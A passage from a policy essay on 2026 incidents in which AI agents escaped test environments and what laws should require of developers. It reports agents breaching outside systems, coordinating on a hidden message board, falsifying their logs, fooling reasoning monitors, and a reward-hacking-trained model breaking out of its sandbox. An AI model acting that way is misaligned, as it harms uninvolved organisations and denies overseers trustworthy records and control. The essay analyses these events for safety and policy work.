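| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About 9 days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's later review | Up to 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's later review | Up to 3 months |
| Anthropic's January case | Anthropic's second review | At least 6 months |

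AISI responded fairly well, stopping every run and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general monitoring of its network, which picked up unusual traffic, rather than from anyone watching the test. By then the agents had been active on the live internet since 25 July. A stranger had to stop the worst attack by refusing the code, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

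Hugging Face caught its intruder and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. This counts heavily against OpenAI's monitoring, although the company did have warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed or failed to act on several of them. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, agents overloaded the service that hosted the board. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that outage did not know what the earlier signs meant. A rule about who must be told of such signs would have helped more here than better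 detection.

As far as anyone knows, the other victims noticed nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected its models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

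Even that email was nearly missed. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't write to the Australian agency until 10 September, and it used a public address for security tips. According to government documents cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, staff found the message the next day, confirmed the flaw four days later, and left the portal online until that evening. An agent causing serious damage would have had almost three months to do so.

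A period without reported incidents is therefore evidence that agents were behaving well only if someone was looking for incidents. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million records is more reassuring. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, and the search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. An earlier search of 141,000 records had missed the January case because Anthropic had overlooked a set of tests with internet access.

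Some records are also less reliable than they look. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked out how to make their logs show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. These findings explain the need for evidence beyond such transcripts, which the Office of Rep. Casar had requested from Anthropic. AISI's alarm did not have this weakness because it came from network traffic rather than the agent's own account.

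### Crash tests without seat belts

Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, argues that people are drawing the wrong lesson from most of these incidents, because AI developers and testers had removed safeguards from the agents that caused trouble. Hanania compares this to testing cars without seat belts, airbags or automatic brakes. Many crash-test dummies would be destroyed, but that would not show that cars are inherently unsafe. Hanania accepts that there are reasons to worry but thinks some of the coverage has been too alarmist.

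The comparison fits AISI's test best, since AISI chose to remove both limits. The developers' own estimates of what their production safeguards would have stopped also support it. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The incidents, like Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, are therefore poor evidence of how often a public model with safeguards would attack someone, but better evidence of the intrinsic hazard.

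A car that destroys crash-test dummies when they aren't wearing seat belts is dangerous, and seat belts make it acceptable. Hanania's analogy therefore supports the view that safeguards work, and it fits badly with the idea that there was never much danger.

Critics can also reply that these tests reached systems outside the test environment. They harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part. Anthropic had believed its machines were offline, and OpenAI had tested its sandbox before relying on it, but in both companies' tests the isolation was either missing or failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

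Not all the incidents happened in hacking tests for which safeguards had been turned off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the Australian breaches happened during an evaluation, but the task was to look up statistics. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another and reached the internet in May, during training. If California is right, the September escape also happened during training. A company can postpone a risky test until safeguards are ready, but it cannot make a model without training it. Safeguards that a developer adds only at release cannot protect anyone from an agent that escapes during training.

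Hanania also argues that the dangers of new technologies usually become clear quickly. People died as soon as cars, aeroplanes and railways were introduced. If AI followed the same pattern, several years without a catastrophe would be a good sign. But this argument works best for dangers that are frequent and visible from the start. Manufacturers sold CFCs for decades before chemists realised that these chemicals could destroy ozone. And while the first cars could already kill people, the models that could break into Hugging Face appeared only in 2026.

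### Faulty equipment or faulty models

A related view is that the incidents were ordinary engineering faults. The Korea Times took roughly this position, and so did Anthropic at first. In July it said its own cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Someone had left a connection open, and Claude had attacked real computers because it had been told they could not be real.

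Faulty tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that many of the agents involved had been given tasks that were impossible by the intended method. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions also left the agent with no apparent solution within the rules. The routine remedies are to check that the machine is offline, state which targets are allowed, and make sure the task has a solution.

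Anthropic has since revised its view of the models, after replaying the incidents from different points and changing the evidence Claude saw. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now describes Mythos 5's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and says the company relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs.

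The faults in the equipment do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because different models behaved differently in the same faulty set-up. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. But Anthropic found a similar difference in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

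Engineering faults can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. An ordinary fault, such as a badly built training environment, may therefore change how a model behaves in situations the engineers never tested.

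Both explanations can be true of the same incident. Anthropic's cases required both an open connection and a model that would use it, so removing either would have prevented them. An ordinary fault can also have severe consequences. Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, since a stuck valve can start a serious reactor accident.

### How close to disaster

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the Hugging Face attack was a "major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. Others saw a contained incident with little damage. Dillon and Tinsley found that people judge a near miss partly by how someone describes it, so a numerical measure of the attack's severity would help settle the disagreement.

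Nuclear regulators produce such numbers by analysing precursors, which are events that could have been one step towards an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979. Analysts start with a model of the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core. They mark the equipment that failed in the real event as failed, leave the rest at its normal failure rates, and calculate the chance that the remaining protection would also have failed. For example, if two backup pumps were still available and each fails independently once in 100 attempts, the chance that both would have failed is one in 10,000.

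The commission counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The lining had held, but analysts put the probability of core damage at about six in a thousand. Their analysis gave a measure of how much the plant's accident-free record depended on luck.

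The same arithmetic would work for AI. Suppose there had been eight serious incidents, each with a 1% chance of becoming a disaster. The chance that at least one would have done so is:

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

The record would still be clean more than 92% of the time. The result depends strongly on both inputs, however:

| Chance of disaster per incident | With 8 incidents | With 80 incidents |
|---|---|---|
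| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.98% |

The clean record can rule out only the highest of these values. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, eight incidents without a disaster are compatible with a chance of disaster of up to 31% per incident, and 80 with up to 3.7%. The 7.7% chance of at least one disaster also assumes that the eight incidents were independent. If they had all depended on the same piece of luck, the chance would be 1%.

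Nobody has established either input for AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. California says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times and had made 27 of those cases public. Most of these incidents may have been trivial, and no agreed rule exists for counting them, so the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents could count as one incident or many.

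The probability per incident is even harder to estimate. Engineers know how often a type of pump fails because they have operated thousands of them for years. No comparable figures exist for how often a volunteer rejects malicious code from a persuasive agent, and a more capable model could make any figure out of date. Unlike a broken pump, an agent can also search for a way around the next barrier, so multiplying separately measured failure rates could understate the risk.

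Reactor analysts also know what the disaster would be and which failures lead to it. For AI, nobody has mapped the steps from a stolen password to mass death. The agents in these incidents were trying to complete tests, and neither METR nor Anthropic describes one that was trying to cause mass harm. A sceptic can reasonably estimate that each incident had a close to zero chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone more worried can answer that the same abilities would be far more dangerous in an agent with a different task, or in the hands of someone who wanted to do damage, which may be true but concerns the risk from other incidents.

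According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to collect some of the missing evidence by establishing which safeguards were active, what caused the behaviour, and whether the agent would have gone further under other conditions. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Anthropic's replays are a start on the last of these. Its research model stopped attacking when it identified the target as real, and in July the company took this as a hopeful sign. When researchers reran the model from points in the same record, it continued the attack most of the time. The replays therefore showed that the good outcome was partly luck, and measured how much. Researchers could measure other steps in a similar way, for instance by sending harmless imitations of malicious code to maintainers who had agreed to take part. That would replace some guesses with measured rates, but no replay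 can measure the last step, from a compromised company to a catastrophe.

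## From proof that safeguards work to a legal duty to keep them

Proof that an AI safeguard works is not enough to justify a law requiring it. Sunscreen prevents skin cancer, but governments generally let people decide whether to wear it. Supporters of a law also have to show that developers won't reliably keep the safeguard by choice, that the law would preserve it or extend it to developers who lack it, and that the harm it prevents outweighs the burden it imposes. Tests of classifiers and sandboxes provide little evidence about any of these three points.

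### Whether developers keep their promises

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

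Anthropic had hoped to influence those competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that it wanted the policy to make safeguards a condition of launching new models and to encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. Anthropic had already weakened the pledge once. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, pointed out in April 2025 that the company had deleted a commitment to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. After Anthropic dropped the pledge itself, some critics concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

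That conclusion goes too far. Anthropic dropped a promise about its future conduct, not a safeguard it was using. During the same year, it kept refusal training, built stronger classifiers and withheld Mythos Preview from general sale. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities. Neither company did these things because a law specifically required them.

The difference may depend on how much a safeguard burdens the developer's business. Anthropic's newest classifiers rarely flag ordinary exchanges, and they protect the company from scandal. A pause in training could put it months behind its rivals. If so, developers will usually keep safeguards that burden them little and abandon more burdensome ones under pressure. Grok is an exception, because xAI would have lost little by having it refuse to undress strangers in photographs, yet the company restricted the practice only after a public outcry.

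Some of the restraint that followed the summer's incidents seriously disrupted developers' schedules. Axios reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Reuters reports that it later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Stanton reports that the company says no incident prompted the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

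These delays are the best evidence that voluntary restraint can survive competition, but that evidence is limited. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies continued to release leading models in the same period. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused the company of presenting a missed schedule as moral restraint. Outsiders cannot easily check that accusation, although Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October and described it as protection against theft of the model.

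The threat of legislation also makes the delays hard to interpret. City Journal quotes Gavoor's argument that companies govern themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". By autumn 2026 developers faced investigations, lawsuits and a Congress about to change hands. Their restraint is evidence of how they behave when they expect a law, and they might behave differently if legislators ruled one out. Sceptics of regulation therefore can't treat all this restraint as proof that a law is unnecessary.

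### One company's retreat

Amodei's warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public does not depend on most companies being careless.

A calculation supports part of this. Six companies signed the White House agreement. Suppose that each has a 95% chance of keeping a particular safeguard in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all six keep it is 0.95⁶, or 74%, over one year and 0.95²⁴, or 29%, over four years.

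The companies probably don't make these decisions independently, because OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements when a competitor lacks comparable ones. If companies follow one another, they would all keep the safeguard in more years than calculated, but a retreat would more often involve several companies.

How much harm a company causes by dropping a safeguard also depends on what would have happened anyway. Dropping classifiers changes little if attackers can already get the same help from an open-weight model. But an agent that escapes from a careless company does additional damage, however well other companies contain theirs.

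### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires AI developers to publish a safety plan, rather than to use specific safeguards. Large developers of the models trained with the most computing power must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model inside the company. They must also follow the framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

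However, the developer writes the framework and can revise it as long as it publishes the changes and the reasons. Under such a law, a company must honor a pause pledge in its framework only until it deletes the pledge. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company's legally enforceable promises may therefore be narrower than its voluntary ones.

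New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. The Decoder describes both laws, and Illinois's SB 315, as transparency bills that Anthropic supported.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by placing additional duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can impose fines and restrict or withdraw a model. The Act requires safeguards but lets providers choose which ones. A code of practice, which companies may sign to help demonstrate compliance, lists suitable measures.

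The White House Accord has no legal force. It asks companies for internal controls, a team to check that models operate as intended, outside auditors and an independent board committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* notes that the accord includes no government oversight. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates for some of these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would hire an auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

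| Safeguard | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Only if the developer's framework promises it | The code lists it as an option | No reported commitment |
| Monitoring | Developers must report serious incidents but choose how to look for them | Developers must track and report serious incidents; the code lists filters as an option | Internal team and outside auditor |
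| Staged release | Only if the developer's framework promises it | The code lists it as an option; the Commission can restrict a model | No reported commitment |
| Agent permissions | The framework must address risks from internal use | General duty to reduce risk, without a fixed list of permissions | Controls against models accessing systems in unexpected ways |

The reporting duties work only when a developer knows what happened. Anthropic took up to three months to discover that its models had broken into outside systems, and a reporting deadline does not make a company look for incidents it hasn't noticed. Many of the 2026 incidents happened in training or testing. Disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's first three cases, but neither state law specifically requires developers to do this. The Accord comes closest to addressing that problem,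 but a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

Governor Newsom's recommendations include baseline standards and a shutdown power, which would move California towards a duty to use safeguards. Until legislators adopt something similar, a developer in the United States can comply with these state laws by honestly describing a weak plan and then following it.

### What Amodei would add

Anthropic had preferred transparency laws because the risks were not yet clear enough for precise rules. According to The Decoder, Amodei argued in June 2026 that Mythos Preview had made the risks clear enough. Anthropic then proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

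Those developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic suggested a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. A government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model.

Amodei's November essay extends these ideas to models that a company uses only internally. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training such a model or using it internally. Licensed bodies or government agencies would test it, and outside evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to the company's safety work. The government could also stop a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to Infocom.

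The proposals would require developers to prove that their protections are adequate but would not prescribe a particular classifier or form of refusal training. Leaving the method open fits the evidence reasonably well, since the better classifier designs of 2026 replaced designs that were only a year old.

The waiting period of 60 to 90 days has much less evidence behind it. It is a form of staged release inside the company, which gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were still "too fast", Common Dreams reports. No experiment shows whether 60 days is enough, or whether it prevents much more harm than Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

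Anthropic could start to find out how long a mandatory wait should be by recording when its staff discover each serious fault in a new model. If they found 20 faults in the first two weeks and two in the next ten weeks, a long wait would be hard to justify as a way to find more faults. If they found 20 every two weeks, a 14-day wait would clearly be too short. The count would miss faults that nobody finds, so it could support a longer wait more easily than it could prove a short one safe.

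Anthropic's political activity is a reason for caution about its commitment to these proposals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws. The draft would also have let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says he will make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes testing that promise by writing the bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

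### Developers in other countries

Most of the evidence about safeguards comes from a few American companies, but some of it should apply abroad. Refusals and blocked requests work much the same way wherever the developer is based, and Moonshot's filtering of cyber material reduced a Chinese model's hacking ability. An evaluator could run the same on/off test on any developer's model.

The evidence does not transfer as easily to open-weight models, because developers cannot monitor private copies. A duty to monitor reliably would effectively ban the open release of any model it covered. Tests on closed American models can show what monitoring achieves, but not that this benefit would outweigh the loss of open models, which defenders also use.

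A treaty's effect also depends on how many developers comply with it. Suppose a treaty required every developer to use a safeguard that blocks 90% of dangerous help, but the states that signed had only half the world's relevant models. If attackers could switch freely to the other half, the treaty might prevent very little, even though the American evidence about the safeguard would still be correct.

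Amodei distinguishes several levels of international agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks a ban on narrow uses, such as producing biological weapons, is the most feasible. Shared testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast models can improve themselves harder still. The present evidence fits that order, since many experiments measure whether a model gives dangerous biological answers, but the case for slowing self-improvement still rests largely on argument.

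A country could also act alone by regulating the models offered in its market. The EU Act imposes duties on foreign providers that place models on the European market, but it does not stop someone outside Europe from downloading and misusing the same models.

If the United States acts alone, it may lose some of its lead over China. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts that lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A delay of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of it if it held back progress for the whole period. The delay to progress could be shorter, because the rule would restrict only using a model to build its successors, but the wait would recur with each significantly more capable model. Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would bind suppliers rather than Chinese developers.

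### Whether companies or courts could do it better

Gavoor favors self-regulation because companies can revise their practices faster than legislatures can revise statutes. He warns that regulatory text "ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". In a related argument, Holden Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) recommends that companies adopt imperfect safety practices early and revise them often, much as they develop products, because research could take decades to mature.

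If a statute in early 2025 had required separate classifiers for requests and answers, it might have barred Anthropic from adopting the apparently more robust classifier designs of 2026.

A law can avoid this by requiring a result and letting the developer choose the method. For example, it could require that independent experts, given a fixed number of hours, fail to get detailed answers to a confidential list of questions. The regulator would have to change the questions often, because a developer that knew them could train the model to refuse those and little else. AISI's automated jailbreaks show that the attacks would need updating too.

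City Journal, which supports Gavoor's view, suggests an industry body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that supervises American securities firms. But FINRA operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, and firms cannot ignore it. The example supports letting experts outside the legislature write the detailed rules, but it is much weaker support for making compliance voluntary, which went badly in the early years of Responsible Care.

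Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission until 2025, says that Meta began regulating itself around 2018 largely to forestall government scrutiny, and that later trials revealed the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. One company's conduct does not prove that AI developers will do the same, but it is another reason to doubt self-regulation, and it shows why a regulator would want access to their records.

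Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, would rely on transparency and the courts. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he accepts that leading models can meaningfully help with cyberattacks and biology, but he thinks the government would cause more problems than it solved if it told developers how to reduce these risks. Under his proposal, developers would publish their safety practices, injured people would sue under existing law, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years.

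Ball is right that a law does not have to name a safeguard for courts to expect one. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution reduces that probability without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose a classifier costs $50 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by 10 percentage points. The expected saving is $100 million a year, so omitting the classifier would be negligent under this formula. Good evidence that a safeguard works can therefore create pressure to use it even without new legislation.

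Liability is less suitable for the largest disasters, because compensation cannot undo deaths and a company may be unable to pay for all the damage. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most about a tenth of their losses from it, so it would have too little financial reason to prevent the rest. A victim would also have to show that the model contributed to the attack, which could be difficult if the attacker had used several models and an ordinary search engine.

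For these reasons, many people who want to use existing law also want to go beyond it. Khan argues that product liability and negligence law already apply to AI companies, and notes that several judges have let such cases proceed. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and truly independent supervision. Amodei would keep liability even for companies that comply with new rules, but does not think liability alone is enough. thezvi agrees on both points. Ball's transparency requirement would still be useful under a stricter law, because outsiders cannot check a safeguard they don't know exists.

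### Who gains from the rules

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers but new ones cannot. It also questions the independence of evaluators and reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years. An evaluator might hesitate to fail a customer that pays it so much.

The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal address part of the objection. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget would be exempt, even if it trained a very large model. But the exemption leaves a gap because a small developer could publish a dangerous open-weight model. Anthropic expects that dangerous models will take less computing to train, and it would eventually base the thresholds on capability. That would close some of the gap by covering small companies that the original thresholds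 exempt.

A government could reduce this burden by paying for small developers' tests, perhaps with a levy on large developers. It could also choose the evaluators itself, so that they did not depend on pleasing developers. Neither measure would remove the advantage of having a large legal department. But a rule that Anthropic might profit from can still be useful, just as a fire code can be useful even if a sprinkler manufacturer lobbied for it.

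According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulators do not know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so official approval could give false reassurance. A law could partly guard against this by making approval temporary and requiring a new test after any major change, but it could not fix an inadequate test.

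### Safeguards that work until they don't

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) object in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures could increase the total harm if failure is inevitable, if failure does more harm when the system is more powerful, and if safeguards let developers build more powerful systems before the failure happens.

Suppose a poorly protected system has a 90% chance of failing early and causing 1 unit of damage. With good safeguards, it avoids that failure, and developers go on to build a system that has a probability q of failing and causing 10 units of damage. The expected damage is 0.9 units without the safeguards and 10q with them, so the safeguards help only if q is below 9%. If the later failure is certain, the safeguards make the expected damage about 11 times greater.

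The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards prevent failure or only postpone it. Postponement can still be useful if researchers use the time to learn how to avoid the later failure, or if society improves its defences. People might also learn very little from the early failures, since a company that suffers a small incident may repair one server and continue.

The objection applies to both voluntary and mandatory safeguards, since either could encourage developers to continue. It supports a rule that restricts capability when protection falls behind, such as Amodei's proposal to block models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. The rule would work only if evaluators could recognise the danger before a model became too powerful to contain.

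Collman and colleagues doubt that developers understand the danger well enough. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but in their own names, they reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They contrast this with NASA, which publishes estimates of catastrophic failure and thresholds for stopping. They add that protecting 99% of a system may achieve little against an adversary that searches for the remaining 1%.

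Some of their evidence is out of date. In 2025 they wrote that jailbreak protections tended to fail within minutes or days, but later classifiers withstood many hours of organised attack. Their argument about unknown dangers does not depend on that claim, because a classifier for biological weapons does not stop an agent from finding an unexpected route out of its sandbox.

Representative Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit systems that surpass human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Common Dreams quotes Amodei's reply that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. thezvi objects that this argument applies only to a pause by one side. Amodei does not make clear whether he would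 support a pause by every relevant country.

We cannot use the experiments to decide between Amodei and Casar, because nobody has tested these safeguards on the kind of system Casar wants to ban. The experiments do support using safeguards on existing models. A government could require those safeguards now and still prohibit much more powerful systems. The prohibition would need a workable legal definition, and "surpasses human intellectual abilities" is hard to test when a model far exceeds most people at mathematics but fails at some ordinary tasks.

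### The cost of being wrong

A government can make two mistakes with a safeguard. If it keeps one that does nothing, developers spend money on it and legitimate users face delays or refusals. Some of those users may be designing vaccines or repairing software, so people can die as a result. If it drops one that works, people suffer harm that the safeguard would have prevented.

Suppose that a required safeguard costs society $500 million a year. If it works, it reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The government should keep it when the probability that it works, multiplied by the expected saving, exceeds $500 million. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the size of the catastrophe:

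| Damage from one catastrophe | Expected yearly saving if the safeguard works | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | Never justified |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | More than 50% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | More than 5% |

For a $1 billion disaster, the lower limit in Anthropic's proposed bill, the safeguard costs 500 times as much as it saves. For a $10 trillion disaster, even someone who strongly doubts that the safeguard works should keep it. But a large enough figure can justify almost any precaution, so supporters should be careful about relying on very large disasters. Their case is stronger when the safeguard also prevents frequent smaller harms that investigators can count, such as data theft.

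Reversibility also favours keeping a safeguard while the evidence is uncertain, because a legislature can repeal a useless requirement, but nobody can reverse a mass killing or recall every copy of an open-weight model. This argument holds only if repeal is realistic, and often it isn't, because officials face the same lopsided incentives that Quiggin saw behind Y2K spending.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Ball's proposal includes one for its restriction on state laws, which would expire after three years, but not for its transparency duties. A similar clause could apply to a required classifier or waiting period.

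The renewal clause would be dangerous if legislators based their decision on the absence of a catastrophe. After three years without one, sceptics and supporters would still disagree about whether the safeguard had worked or been an unnecessary expense. Renewal should depend instead on tests with the safeguard on and off, audits of monitoring records, and comparisons with less protected models.

Both sides could also register forecasts before the law took effect, so that neither could claim to have been right whatever happened. For example, they could state the probability that switching off the required classifier in a contained test would at least triple the number of successful attacks. Suppose supporters say 80% and sceptics say 30%. If successful attacks at least triple, the result favours the supporters' view by 2.7 to 1 (0.8/0.3). If they don't, it favours the sceptics' view by 3.5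 to 1 (0.7/0.2).

The forecasts should cover whether companies keep their promises as well as whether safeguards work. Supporters of self-regulation could start with the dates in the White House Accord and predict how many of the six companies will have an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and how many will still use the same safeguards two years later. The second prediction would be more informative, because hiring an auditor is easy. If most companies kept expensive safeguards after the threat of legislation had faded, that would be evidence against the need for a mandate.

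An independent body would have to run the tests, since developers and their critics would both have reasons to choose tests that favour their side. The law should state in advance what happens if the results are unclear. In that case, it makes sense to extend a restriction on publishing a dangerous model's parameters for another year, because publication is permanent. A requirement to use a particular classifier could lapse more safely if the developer could switch the classifier back on within hours and outside monitors were watching for harm that builds up slowly enough to be stopped.
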